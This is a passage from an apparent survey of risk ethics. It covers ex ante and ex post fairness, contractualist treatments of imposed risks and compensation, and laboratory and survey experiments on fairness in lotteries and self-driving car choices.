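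Fleurbaey objects that weighted mixtures combine the faults of the two approaches. For example, the mixture with α = ½ ranks 1.9 each above B, although both patients expect more from B, so it violates ex ante Pareto. It also ranks B above improved A (a sure 4.2 for Ann), by 1.5 to 1.05, although improved A has the better outcome however the coin lands. Fleurbaey and colleagues add that mixtures let unaffected people influence the ranking. Saito's model has a related problem. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) finds that choices based on it can violate first-order stochastic dominance, which favours an option that is at least as likely as another to reach every payoff level and more likely to reach some.

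The charge is correct, but a mixture's violations can be smaller than those of a purely ex ante criterion. With the same rank weights, a purely ex ante judge would choose the coin until Ann's sure payoff reached 8, while a judge using the mixture would choose it only until her payoff reached 6. Someone who thinks that chances and results both matter may accept these smaller violations in order to give weight to both.

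### Letting fair chances count afterwards

Another way to combine the two concerns is to judge each final outcome partly by the chances people had. In one example, Fleurbaey and colleagues replace each person's final utility with a weighted average of their final and expected utility. With equal weights, heads in prospect B counts as 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, instead of 4 and 0. The loser of a fair toss therefore counts as better off than someone who never had a chance.

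Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, leave the final amounts alone and adjust the score of the outcome. They work with amounts of a resource, but the method is easy to see if we treat Ann's and Bob's utilities as those amounts. In one family of criteria, the judge finds the equal level for each outcome and multiplies it by a factor that falls when expectations are unequal. With square roots throughout, the factor is

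((√(1 + E[u_Ann]) + √(1 + E[u_Bob]))/2)² / (1 + average expectation)

In A, Ann expects 4 and Bob expects 0, so the factor is 2.62/3, or about 0.87. The other three prospects give Ann and Bob equal expectations, so their factor is 1. A's score falls to 0.87, while B stays at 1, D at 1.5 and C at 2. The coin toss now ranks above giving the drug to Ann, and the judge's ranking of risks that the patients share doesn't change.

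The coin toss also beats improved A, which scores 0.91, so the judge still gives up some benefit for fairness. Unlike Diamond's judge, this judge doesn't have to regret the choice afterwards, because by the judge's own standard an outcome of 4 and 0 after equal chances is better than 4.2 and 0 after unequal ones. This makes Broome's proposal an explicit formula, but someone still has to decide how large the adjustment should be.

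A second family of criteria gives more weight, in every outcome, to people with worse prospects. Suppose Ann and Bob end up with the same amount, but Ann had the better prospects. Under these criteria, a small transfer from Ann to Bob is an improvement. The first family gives no reason for the transfer, because it treats people symmetrically once their expectations are fixed. The transfer makes sense if poor prospects are a harm that deserves compensation, but a judge who cares only about how people fare in the end would see it as creating inequality for no reason.

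Bardier and colleagues say their fairness principles are not yet strong enough to single out one simple family, and Bardier (2026) still lists the paper as work in progress.

### A puzzle about attitudes to risk

All these criteria need a way to compare how well off people are. Ann's and Bob's utilities came from their choices between gambles, but a hospital that compares two patients' health doesn't normally ask how they feel about gambling. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that leaving this question out causes trouble even before anyone considers inequality. They begin with three principles:

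- If one person is at least as well off as another however chance falls, that person is at least as well off overall.
- When comparing prospects for the same person, the judge follows that person's own attitude to risk.
- When there is no risk, attitudes to risk make no difference to how well off people are.

No ranking satisfies all three principles. Suppose Ann and Bob care only about income and face the same gamble, with an even chance that both get $10,000 or both get $40,000. Ann is cautious and finds the gamble as good as a sure $22,500, while Bob finds it as good as a sure $25,000. Whichever outcome occurs, they will have equal incomes and be equally well off, so by the first principle they are equally well off facing the gamble. Ann is as well off with the gamble as with $22,500, and Bob with $22,500 is as well off as Ann with $22,500. Bob must then be as well off with $22,500 as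 with the gamble, but he prefers the gamble.

We could give up the first principle and compare the sure amounts that people find as good as their gambles. Suppose Bob's gamble now pays only $9,000 or $37,000, which he finds as good as a sure $23,000. He would count as better off than Ann, even though she will have more money whatever the outcome. A government could use the same reasoning to justify an education programme that makes people less cautious but is certain to leave them poorer. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this the least attractive solution, partly because the government would want to cancel the programme once it knew the outcome.

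They consider the other two solutions reasonable. The judge could use one socially acceptable attitude to risk for everyone, but would then overestimate how well a very cautious person fares facing a large gamble. Alternatively, the judge could treat caution as a burden even when there is no risk, so that Ann counts as worse off than Bob when both have the same certain income.

The same contradiction arises for groups, even if the judge follows people's attitudes to risk only when everyone is equal in every outcome. The expected equally distributed equivalent depends on that condition. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2016) had extended the criterion to people with different attitudes to risk. The judge first ignores those attitudes and replaces each outcome with an equally good one in which everyone is equal, then uses the attitudes to evaluate the resulting gamble.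 This method assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences, so it can't settle cases like the education programme, where the policy changes how people feel about risk.

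## When a risk falls on people who did not choose it

Ann and Bob both stood to gain from the drug, but a third party bears a risk that someone else chose, and often gains nothing. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, compare a robotaxi's passengers with the other people on the road. Both groups depend on the company's decisions about how the car drives. But the passengers chose to ride, while pedestrians and other drivers can only keep the cars off their streets by campaigning for a ban. Except where traffic law limits it, the company has arbitrary power over them, which political theorists call domination. Douglas and colleagues conclude that the company must reduce the risk and answer to other road users for its decisions. If it doesn't, it wrongs them even if no car ever hits anyone.

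Suikkanen (2019) makes a similar point in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, using an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Jones puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can't complain of being shot, but he can complain that Jones put his life at risk. If it does fire, both complaints apply.

So a person can have a valid complaint about being put at risk even if they are never harmed. But almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so we need to know how strong these complaints are.

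### Comparing complaints one at a time

Much of this debate takes place among contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. They hold that an act is right if we could justify it to each person by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To choose between options, they find the strongest complaint that any one person could make against each, and pick the option for which that complaint is weakest. They don't add different people's complaints together.

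In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people were watching, leaving him there would maximize Harsanyi's sum. A contractualist would rescue him, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much from the interruption as he would from further shocks.

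When the results are uncertain, contractualists disagree about whose complaints to compare:

- **Ex ante contractualism** compares the complaints of particular people before anyone knows the outcome. Each complaint shrinks in proportion to the probability of harm, so a 1-in-500 risk of death counts 1/500 as much as certain death.
- **Ex post contractualism** compares the complaints of whoever will turn out to be harmed. If somebody is almost sure to die, that person's complaint counts in full, even though nobody knows yet who it will be.

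Ex post contractualism, like ex post evaluation, doesn't rely on hindsight. But its simplest version is based on the worst complaint that is almost sure to arise, rather than on an average over all possible outcomes.

### One named person or a thousand small risks

Suppose a chemical plant's control system can prevent an explosion in two ways. Option X kills Carol, who lives next to the plant. Option Y releases a chemical over a town of 1,000 people, each of whom has an independent 1-in-500 chance of a fatal reaction, so we should expect two deaths from Y.

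If Carol's complaint against certain death has a strength of 1, each resident's complaint against Y has a strength of 0.002, so an ex ante contractualist chooses Y. They would make the same choice for a city of a million people, where Y would kill about 2,000, because contractualists do not add the residents' complaints together.

An ex post contractualist cares about whether somebody will die. The probability that all 1,000 residents survive is 0.998^1000, or about 0.14, so there is about an 86% chance of at least one death. If we treat that as almost certain, the strongest complaint against each option is a death. Scanlon let the number of people harmed break such ties, so the two expected deaths then count in favour of X.

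A more careful version, described in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021), takes the 86% into account by ranking the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. Whoever is worst off in the town has a 0.86 probability of dying, the second worst off 0.59, the third 0.32, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2, the expected number of deaths. Carol's complaint is still the strongest single one, but only by a small margin. An ex post contractualist who allows people to combine complaints of similar strength will again choose X.

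### When everyone shares the same fate

Now suppose that option Y releases a different gas, which has a 1-in-500 chance of turning toxic. If it does, everyone in the town dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as before.

An ex ante contractualist still chooses Y, since nobody's complaint has changed. But the chance that anyone dies has fallen from 86% to 0.2%, so the worst-off resident's complaint now has a strength of only 0.002. The ex post contractualist, who objected to a few scattered deaths, has therefore lost the main reason for resisting Y and now accepts a small chance that the whole town dies.

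The table shows four ways to arrange two expected deaths among 1,000 people.

| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Chance that anyone dies | Chance that 100 or more die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named people die | Certain death for two, none for the rest | 100% | 0 |
| A random draw picks two people | 1 in 500 | 100% | 0 |
| Independent risks | 1 in 500 | 86% | Practically 0 |
| All die or none do | 1 in 500 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

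The first and third rows show why Keeney saw a conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding catastrophe. When risks are independent, the variance of the number of deaths is the sum of p(1 − p) over everyone, where p is each person's probability of dying. The variance is 0 if two named people are certain to die and the other 998 face no risk. If all 1,000 people share the risk equally, it is 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.998, or about 2. For a given expected number of deaths, making independent risks more equal always raises the variance, so an unusually high death toll becomes more likely.

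The random draw avoids the conflict, because everyone has the same risk and exactly two people die. But few real hazards work like that, since one person's death doesn't usually protect anybody else. Most shared hazards are more like the last row, where the variance is about 2,000.

Steuwer uses a case like the toxic gas to argue against ex post contractualism. A death is just as bad for the person who dies no matter how many others die, so ex post contractualists have reason to treat all four arrangements alike. They also have reason to discount complaints when harm is unlikely. They can't do both in the gas case. To object to the gas as strongly as to the random draw, they would have to add up a thousand tiny complaints, but adding up complaints would also mean leaving the technician in pain for the sake of the football viewers.

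### Frick's case for the ex ante view

The best-known defence of the ex ante view is by Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out its central example before criticizing it. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
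- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whose names we know.

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. If we were treating only one child, Clara, we would choose Vaccine 2, because it would give her an expected 9.99 and Vaccine 1 would give her 8. The same is true of every other child, and treating one child takes nothing from another. Frick concludes that we should give them all Vaccine 2, as ex ante Pareto requires. Whatever happens, we can tell each family that we did what was best for their child when we had to choose. Ex post contractualists have to prefer Vaccine 1, because somebody is virtually certain to die if we use Vaccine 2.

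As Suikkanen reports, Frick also asks why an unlucky child in the group should have a complaint that Clara would not have had if she had been the only patient. The only difference is that if this child had survived, another would probably have died. Counting that difference seems to strengthen one child's complaint with the possible complaints of others, which contractualists don't allow.

Steuwer adds a case in which the ex post verdict depends on who makes the decision. Pollution will cause each of California's 40 million people to lose a little finger unless the authorities use a chemical that gives each person an independent 1-in-40-million risk of death. The chance that somebody in the state will die is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 people, the chance is about 1%. An ex post contractualist might therefore forbid the state to use the chemical but allow every county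 to use it, although each person's risk is the same either way.

The ex ante view seems to permit a rule that lets hospitals seize a few people at random for painful experiments, because such a rule could improve everyone's prospects if the research saved enough lives. Scanlon originally rejected the view because of rules like this. Frick replies with a "decomposition test", which requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone carries it out. The rule fails this test because the people seized face certain harm by the time the experiments begin.

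### When a name changes the answer

Rüger argues that the ex ante view makes too much depend on whether we know who the victim is. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and one box is weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, where breaking glass will permanently scar the hostages and reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, ex ante and ex post contractualists agree that you should save her.

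Now suppose the glass is opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the weak one.

- If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage has an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62.
- If he shoots at the others, each has 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52.

Every hostage now does better in expectation if you let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box, so the ex ante view requires you to do so. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make it right to let someone die to spare other people scars. The number of hostages also matters. Under the ex ante view, you should protect the person in the weak box if there are 19 others but not if there are 21, although each person's injuries would be the same. That looks like adding up small harms, which contractualists set out to avoid.

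An ex ante contractualist can answer that each hostage, thinking only of their own interests, would want you to choose the weak box. But the same argument supports Vaccine 2. Rüger accepts the consequence and advises contractualists to give up ex ante Pareto.

Frick concedes that the view goes too far in another kind of case. Gareth is trapped in a mine. We can pay for his rescue, or spend the money on safety improvements that will reduce the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. The ex ante view favours the rescue, because Gareth's complaint is much stronger than any other miner's. It would still favour the rescue if there were a million other miners and the improvements would save 20,000 lives on average. Frick responds that in such cases we should also consider people's overall well-being, which lies outside contractualism.

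Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could avoid the problem in the same way. Considering overall well-being also wouldn't help with the glass boxes, since scarring 25 people reduces total well-being by 12.5, while one death reduces it by 10. Nor must ex post contractualists abandon Gareth when there are only 100 other miners. The expected number of deaths without the improvements is two, but the chance that two or more miners will die for lack of them is only about 60%.

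### Mixing the two views

Suikkanen proposes that people's complaints, made from an ex post standpoint, should cover both the harm they suffered and the risk they lived under. Under Vaccine 1, each child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having been certain to get one. A child whom Vaccine 2 fails can complain about dying and about having faced a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. If the complaints about risk are strong enough, Vaccine 2 is easier to justify.

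Living under a risk would have to carry a lot of weight to close the gap between the two outcomes. On Rüger's scale, death is a loss of 10 and a paralysed leg is a loss of 2, so the gap is 8. The expected losses are 2 under Vaccine 1 and 0.01 under Vaccine 2, so living under a risk would have to count for about four times the harm expected from it, in addition to any harm that occurs. Suikkanen does not specify this weight and notes that some version of the view will match whatever judgments we start with. This makes counterexamples hard to find, but it also means that we can't use the view to settle how much risk is acceptable.

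Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but bases complaints on objective chances rather than on what anyone knows. Suppose exactly two of the town's residents carry a gene that makes the chemical fatal. Both will die if the system chooses Y, so each has as strong a complaint as Carol, even if nobody can identify them. But if the reactions are truly random, each resident has a good chance of surviving, and Y is permissible. The hostage behind the opaque glass also has a strong complaint, because that hostage is already in the weak box.

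Steuwer supports the distinction with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though the person who first told it couldn't vouch for it. Pilots there had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would have stayed safe. The plan would have doubled the average chance of survival, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the best explanation for the rejection is that it is worse to doom people than to expose them to bad luck.

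On this view, whether a vaccine is ethical depends on whether its side effects come from genes or from random mutations, and regulators may not know which. The view also requires objective chances to exist, which Rüger doubts. Steuwer replies that a coin toss can be a matter of chance for people even if physics determines what every particle does, because nobody can choose to toss a coin with exactly the force that produces heads.

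Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, starts from the idea that many lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. On this view, we can add up claims unless they are too trivial compared with the strongest competing claim. Francis argues that whether a claim is too trivial should depend on how bad the harm would be if it happened, and that the harm's probability then determines how much the claim adds to the total.

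The residents' claims all concern death, so they count alongside Carol's. Together they come to 1,000 × 1/500 = 2, against 1 for Carol, so we should choose X. The answer is the same whether the residents' risks are independent or they all live or die together. In one of Francis's examples, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, because that saves 800 lives on average. On this view, an unlikely catastrophe can outweigh certain deaths, but it gets no weight beyond its expected number of deaths.

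Francis's view is less protective when the competing harms are minor. Suppose we can prevent either the death of one randomly chosen Californian or a migraine for everybody in a very large population. Each Californian has only a tiny risk of dying, so on this view nobody has a claim strong enough to make the migraines irrelevant, and we should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them. If we knew who was going to die, we should save that person.

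Francis defends this difference with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed an estimated 3.3 million people in 2015. If the industry's share of those deaths matches its share of the world economy, making screens for aircraft seats kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It isn't obvious that we should stop making them. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if production were certain to kill several known people every year through a rare allergy. But deaths from air pollution are also much harder to trace to any one product, so the two cases differ in more than whether we know the victims.

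### Whether known victims should come first

The same issue arises in public health. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a "prevention paradox", in which helping the people most at risk can conflict with saving the greatest number. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism explains our intuitions in many of these cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

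Ex post contractualists usually reject a bias towards identified victims. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that their theory commits them to one. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Each option has the same probability of killing one person, so a coin toss might seem fair.

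Zameska disagrees and argues that you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe justifications only to people who exist. If the box is empty and you fire the gun, you have put a real person at risk for the sake of nobody. If you destroy the box, you can justify your choice to the person in front of you and also to anyone who was inside, since the two had equally strong complaints.

This argument will persuade only someone who thinks that acting unjustifiably is worse than causing an equally likely death. It also seems to give Carol no advantage over the town, since all 1,000 residents exist, even though nobody knows which of them will die.

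### Paying for the risk or for the injury

Compensation might make a risk easier to justify to the people who bear it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when part of an aircraft falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay that amount to each injured person, or pay everyone at risk $0.50 in advance and nothing afterwards. Each plan has an expected cost of $5 million.

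Both plans are worth an expected $0.50 to each person at risk. By expected money, an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first plan, and should prefer the second if its advance payment rises to $1. Jeb would then have one arm and $1, and the airlines would owe him nothing more, a result Endörfer calls callous.

Ex post contractualists can explain why Jeb should get the $500,000. His injury gives him the strongest complaint against air travel, and full compensation removes that complaint. The passengers then have the strongest complaint, because they would lose a great deal if flying were forbidden. Compensation therefore weakens the objection that ex post contractualists would have to ban most of modern life.

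An ex ante contractualist might reply that we owe Jeb help simply because he needs it. Endörfer answers that if this help is worth as much as the compensation, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If the help covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be.

A better reply is that expected money is the wrong measure. A large sum matters far more to someone who has lost an arm and a livelihood than small change to someone in good health, so most people would prefer the first plan at the same cost. Endörfer responds that a big enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would change their minds. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion. Endörfer points out that contractualists can object only to what each contributor pays, not to the total. But even if 100 million passengers shared the cost,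 each would pay $1,000 instead of five cents.

The objection applies even if the airlines do pay that much. Jeb would have $10,000 and a missing arm, and the justification would be that he should have welcomed the deal beforehand. That might satisfy someone who had agreed to the deal, but nobody asked Jeb whether he would accept it.

Compensation has limits on any view. Someone who shoots at strangers' legs and then compensates them in full still wrongs them, and no payment can make up for a death. Endörfer accepts that ex post contractualists may have to forbid a practice that is almost certain to kill someone, unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths. On that view, ambulances may run red lights in an emergency if they save more people than they kill, but perhaps airlines should not fly over people's homes.

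## What people choose when they judge lotteries and when they judge outcomes

An AI system that learns its objective from human judgments will pick up people's beliefs about chances and results, including conflicting ones. Economists have tested these beliefs in the laboratory, mostly with small sums of money. They found that many people care about both equal chances and equal results, and that many apply the idea of equal chances differently once they know part of the result.

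### Giving away money and giving away chances

In a dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides money with a stranger who has no say. In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) ran several versions with 76 dictators and 76 recipients, all undergraduates at the University of Maryland. In each version, the dictator could give away any number x of 100 tokens, each worth 10 cents. Every dictator played every version, and a random draw decided which one counted for payment.

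| Task | What happens when the dictator gives x tokens | Average given | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gift | Dictator keeps 100 − x, recipient gets x | 21.1 | 50% |
| Risky gift, large prize | Dictator keeps 100 − x, recipient has an x-in-100 chance of 100 | 15.6 | 49% |
| Risky gift, small prize | Dictator keeps 100 − x, recipient has an x-in-50 chance of 50 | 15.4 | 39% |
| One shared prize | Recipient wins 100 with an x-in-100 chance, otherwise the dictator wins it | 18.2 | 57% |
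| Separate prizes | Same chances as with the shared prize, but both or neither can win | 16.3 | 54% |

The shared prize tests whether people evaluate purely ex post. However the dictator divides the chances, one person ends up with $10 and the other with nothing. Dictators who judge only final distributions, and would even slightly rather win than lose, should therefore keep every token. But 43% of all dictators gave some away, and 16% gave exactly half.

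The gifts test whether people evaluate purely ex ante. A dictator who gives 20 tokens keeps 80, and the recipient's expected payoff is 20, whether the gift is sure or risky. Someone who looks only at expected payoffs should therefore give the same amount in both cases, but the dictators gave about a quarter less when the recipient might get nothing.

Brock and colleagues conclude that people weigh both chances and results, as the mixed criteria do. Their evidence against the purely ex ante view is the weaker part. The recipients saw only their final payoffs, so a recipient who got nothing from a risky gift couldn't tell bad luck from a stingy dictator, and some dictators may have given less because of this. A dislike of unequal results also doesn't fully explain the giving. A lucky recipient could end up ahead of the dictator only with the large prize, so dictators who worried about falling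 behind should have given more in the small-prize task. But among those who gave anything, the average was 30 tokens with the large prize and 26 with the small one.

A sixth task fixed both players' expected payoffs at 50 and let the dictator choose only how much risk each player would bear. Dictators who had been generous when payoffs were certain tended to give the two players more similar gambles.

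### Changing the split halfway through a lottery

Participants in dictator games have their own money at stake, which makes it hard to separate fairness from self-interest. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues avoided this problem in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020) by asking 702 people to divide lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. Each lottery had 20 tickets, and the family with the winning ticket received $10 through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer had already assigned ten of the tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten. Participants saw photographs of possible recipients but didn't know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

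If the computer gives all ten of its tickets to family A, a participant can make the families' chances equal by giving the other ten to family B. In a typical group, about two-thirds of first choices equalized the overall chances in this way.

The experimenters then drew the winning ticket and told participants only whether it was the computer's or their own. If it was their own, participants got an unexpected chance to change how they had divided their ten tickets. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so family B was certain to win unless the participant moved some tickets to family A. The most common change was to give each family five tickets.

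A participant who always does this gives family A a 50% chance of winning with the computer's tickets and a further 50% × 50% = 25% chance of winning with the participant's. Family A's total chance is therefore 75%, although the participant intended 50%. This in effect grants the second toss that Machina's mother refused her son.

Across the four main groups (239 participants), 44.3% of the pairs of first and final choices followed this pattern. In another 17.2%, the participant equalized the overall chances and then did not change them. Experience made little difference, as people who had already made decisions both before and after such news still switched.

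In one group of 72, the experimenters offered to increase the prize if participants gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused an extra 10 cents 75% of the time and an extra $5 47% of the time, so they weren't just choosing at random between options they found equally good. Exactly one family wins either way, so to an impartial judge a $15 prize is better than a $10 prize whichever ticket wins. By refusing, these participants violated statewise dominance, as Diamond's judge does by tossing a coin instead of choosing improved A.

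One family always gets the whole prize and the other gets nothing, so an ex post judge has no reason to prefer one division of the tickets over another, before or after the news. This is true even though Andreoni and colleagues call the split of five tickets each "ex post fair". The participants were trying to equalize chances both times, but after the news they counted only the chances that remained.

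### Inconsistency or a simple rule

People may switch because they are inconsistent. They want the overall chances to be equal, but after the news they are tempted to start again, which undoes their own plan. Or they may be following a rule, such as "if luck has put people in unequal positions, treat them equally now". Someone who follows this rule will split the remaining tickets evenly after the news and see no conflict with the earlier choice.

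The two explanations predict different plans. Andreoni and colleagues asked 46 people to say in advance what should happen if the winning ticket was one of theirs. Someone who cares about overall chances should repeat the original division, because it already specifies who gets the money for every possible winning ticket. But 57% of the plans gave each family five tickets, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. In one of the main groups, where people could revise their choices only after hearing the news, the figures for final choices were 53% and 15%. Participants therefore planned the switch before they heard any news that might have tempted them.

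The explanations also differ on whether people would want to give up the opportunity to revise a plan. Someone who foresees spoiling a good plan should give up the opportunity, while someone who follows the rule should want to keep it. Another 72 people made several decisions with surprise revisions and were then offered this choice. They gave up the opportunity 41% of the time, kept it 30% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't care.

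This result is weaker support for inconsistency than it appears, because the rate at which participants gave up the option to revise varied with their earlier choices. Those who had switched to an even split at both earlier opportunities gave up the option only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. Those who had never revised a decision gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid answering the same question twice. People who kept the option revised 85% of those decisions.

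Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to apply a simple rule consistently, though some people seem to be inconsistent. Participants' explanations support this conclusion. Almost everyone who switched gave equal chances as the reason for both decisions, including one who explained the revision with "Same as before", and nobody mentioned a conflict between the two.

The rule might still rest on a mistake, because participants have to combine the two stages to notice that family A ends up with a 75% chance. Andreoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simpler task where people divided a prize instead of tickets, which suggests that trouble with the arithmetic isn't the whole explanation. But they leave open whether people would stand by the rule after thinking it through. If it is a mistake, people would presumably want someone to point it out before acting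 on their answers.

### Separating dislike of risk from dislike of inequality

A person who turns down a gamble that affects two people may dislike the risk or the inequality the gamble could produce. *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) separated these motives using 178 choices from each of 158 people in an online experiment run from a university in Lima.

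Suppose you can choose a sure 25, an even chance of 45 or 15, or something in between. In one set of choices, your partner always gets the same amount as you. In another, your partner gets 15 when you get 45, and 45 when you get 15. Each of you faces the same gamble in both sets, which differ only in whether you win and lose together, as prospects C and B do. Participants chose the safe option 51% more often when their fates were opposite. Purely ex ante evaluation can't explain this, because everyone's expectations are the same in both. This is better evidence of concern about final inequality than the dictators' smaller gifts, because participants had no selfish reason to treat the two sets differently unless they cared how their payoff compared with their partner's.

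The same people also set the probabilities of two unequal outcomes, such as 85 for you and 5 for your partner, or the reverse. Anyone who satisfies the independence axiom should make one outcome certain, unless the two are equally good. About 60% of participants chose a probability between 0 and 1 in at least half of their 28 decisions. Under a stricter statistical test, at least 53% consistently violated independence. Feldman and López Vargas argue that earlier experiments underestimated this behaviour by offering too few choices, because fairly selfish people share their chances only when the other person gains much more than they themselves lose.

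They also fitted a formula to the 118 participants whose choices were orderly enough. For the median participant, about a fifth of the concern about inequality was about unequal chances, and the rest was about unequal results. A third of the participants gave more weight to chances than to results. These weights depend on the formula, but a designer who used the median would misrepresent a large minority.

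The results count against Saito's way of combining the two concerns. Expected payoffs don't reflect risk, so in a generalized version of Saito's model, people who care more about equal chances should also be more willing to gamble. Feldman and López Vargas found no such relationship.

### An experiment in which risk made no clear difference

In *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023) made the recipient's existing wealth risky instead of the gift. Each dictator in their Strasbourg experiment had €5 and divided another €10. The recipient started with either a sure €5 or an even chance of €0 or €10, and always received whatever the dictator gave.

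Dictators gave an average of €2.23 to recipients with a sure €5 and €1.79 to recipients with the gamble, a difference that was not statistically significant. Letting recipients choose between the two starting positions had no clear effect either. In a second experiment, 66 dictators faced both situations and gave an average of €1.86 when the recipient had the sure €5 and €1.68 when the recipient had the gamble.

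Beaud and colleagues say that the simplest explanation is an ex ante view of fairness without any aversion to risk, since the recipient's expected wealth was the same in both cases. But the main comparison had only 57 pairs on each side and, by their calculation, about a 25% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. Ex post views also make different predictions. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which uses the difference between two people's payoffs, implies that dictators should give less when the recipient's wealth is risky, while a rival formula based on the dictator's share of the total implies that they should give more. If some dictators followed one formula and some the other, their responses could cancel out.

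Beaud and colleagues also report a conflicting result from Engel and Goerg, who found in 2018 that dictators gave more when the recipient's wealth was uncertain, apparently to make sure that nobody was left with nothing. These results don't contradict the Maryland finding that people gave less when the gift was risky, because the risk there was that the money might never reach the recipient.

### From certain crashes to risks on the road

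In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad et al., 2018), the best-known survey on automated driving, people chose who would die when a self-driving car was about to crash. The choices involved no chance, because people knew exactly what would follow from each option. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports that the experiment's website collected almost 40 million judgments from people in 233 countries. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the victims' age and sex. Around the world, people showed strong preferences for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

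Because these comparisons are between certain outcomes, we can't use them to tell whether someone judges risks ex ante or ex post. The two methods agree when nothing is uncertain. Respondents also had to pick who would die, even if they thought a young and an old pedestrian deserved the same chance of survival. When people have a way to treat others equally, many take it, as they did with the Kenyan families' tickets. In Dickerson and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, people also used a coin flip when they could. A survey without such an option can make a wish for equal treatment look like a preference for one kind of victim.

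Critics of these surveys suspected that people would judge very differently if the results were uncertain. Krügel and Matthias Uhl tested this with 1,011 people in the United States, each of whom judged one case. In the standard trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, 92% favoured sacrificing the one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% still did. In that second case, an ex ante contractualist who compared complaints strictly would have let the trolley run on, because each of the five faced a slightly smaller risk of death than the one person, who was certain to die if it was diverted.

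Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually as the five people's chance of escape rose, reaching 49% when that chance was 80%. The expected number of deaths is then one on either track, since 5 × 0.2 = 1 for the group of five. We would expect an even split if most people were counting expected deaths, but it could also come from people with opposite views about whether certain death is worse than a shared risk.

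Krügel and Uhl then made all the risks a hundred times smaller. Where the road narrowed, an empty self-driving car had to endanger either one road worker or five. The risk of hitting the lone worker was 1%, and the risk of hitting the five ranged from 1% down to 0.2%. The answers were almost the same as for the trolley, and when the risks were equal, 90% chose to endanger the lone worker. The independence axiom predicts this similarity, because dividing both risks by a hundred is the same as mixing each option with a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt. People who violate the axiom in Allais's example with money may therefore respect it when they compare risks to life.

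### Choosing where a car should drive

Real cars constantly distribute small risks but rarely choose between victims. For example, a car that keeps further from the vehicle on its left moves closer to the one on its right. In another study, Krügel and Uhl let a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany place a self-driving car at any of 99 positions between two other road users. Moving the car closer to one road user increased the risk of hitting them, and the total risk of a collision was lowest in the middle.

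Suppose an empty self-driving car is between a car with five people in it and a car with only a driver, and any collision kills everyone in the other car. With invented figures, the choice might look like this:

| Per million trips | Middle of the gap | Closer to the lone driver |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each of the five | 1 | 0.6 |
| Risk to the lone driver | 1 | 1.8 |
| Collisions | 2 | 2.4 |
| Expected deaths | 6 | 4.8 |

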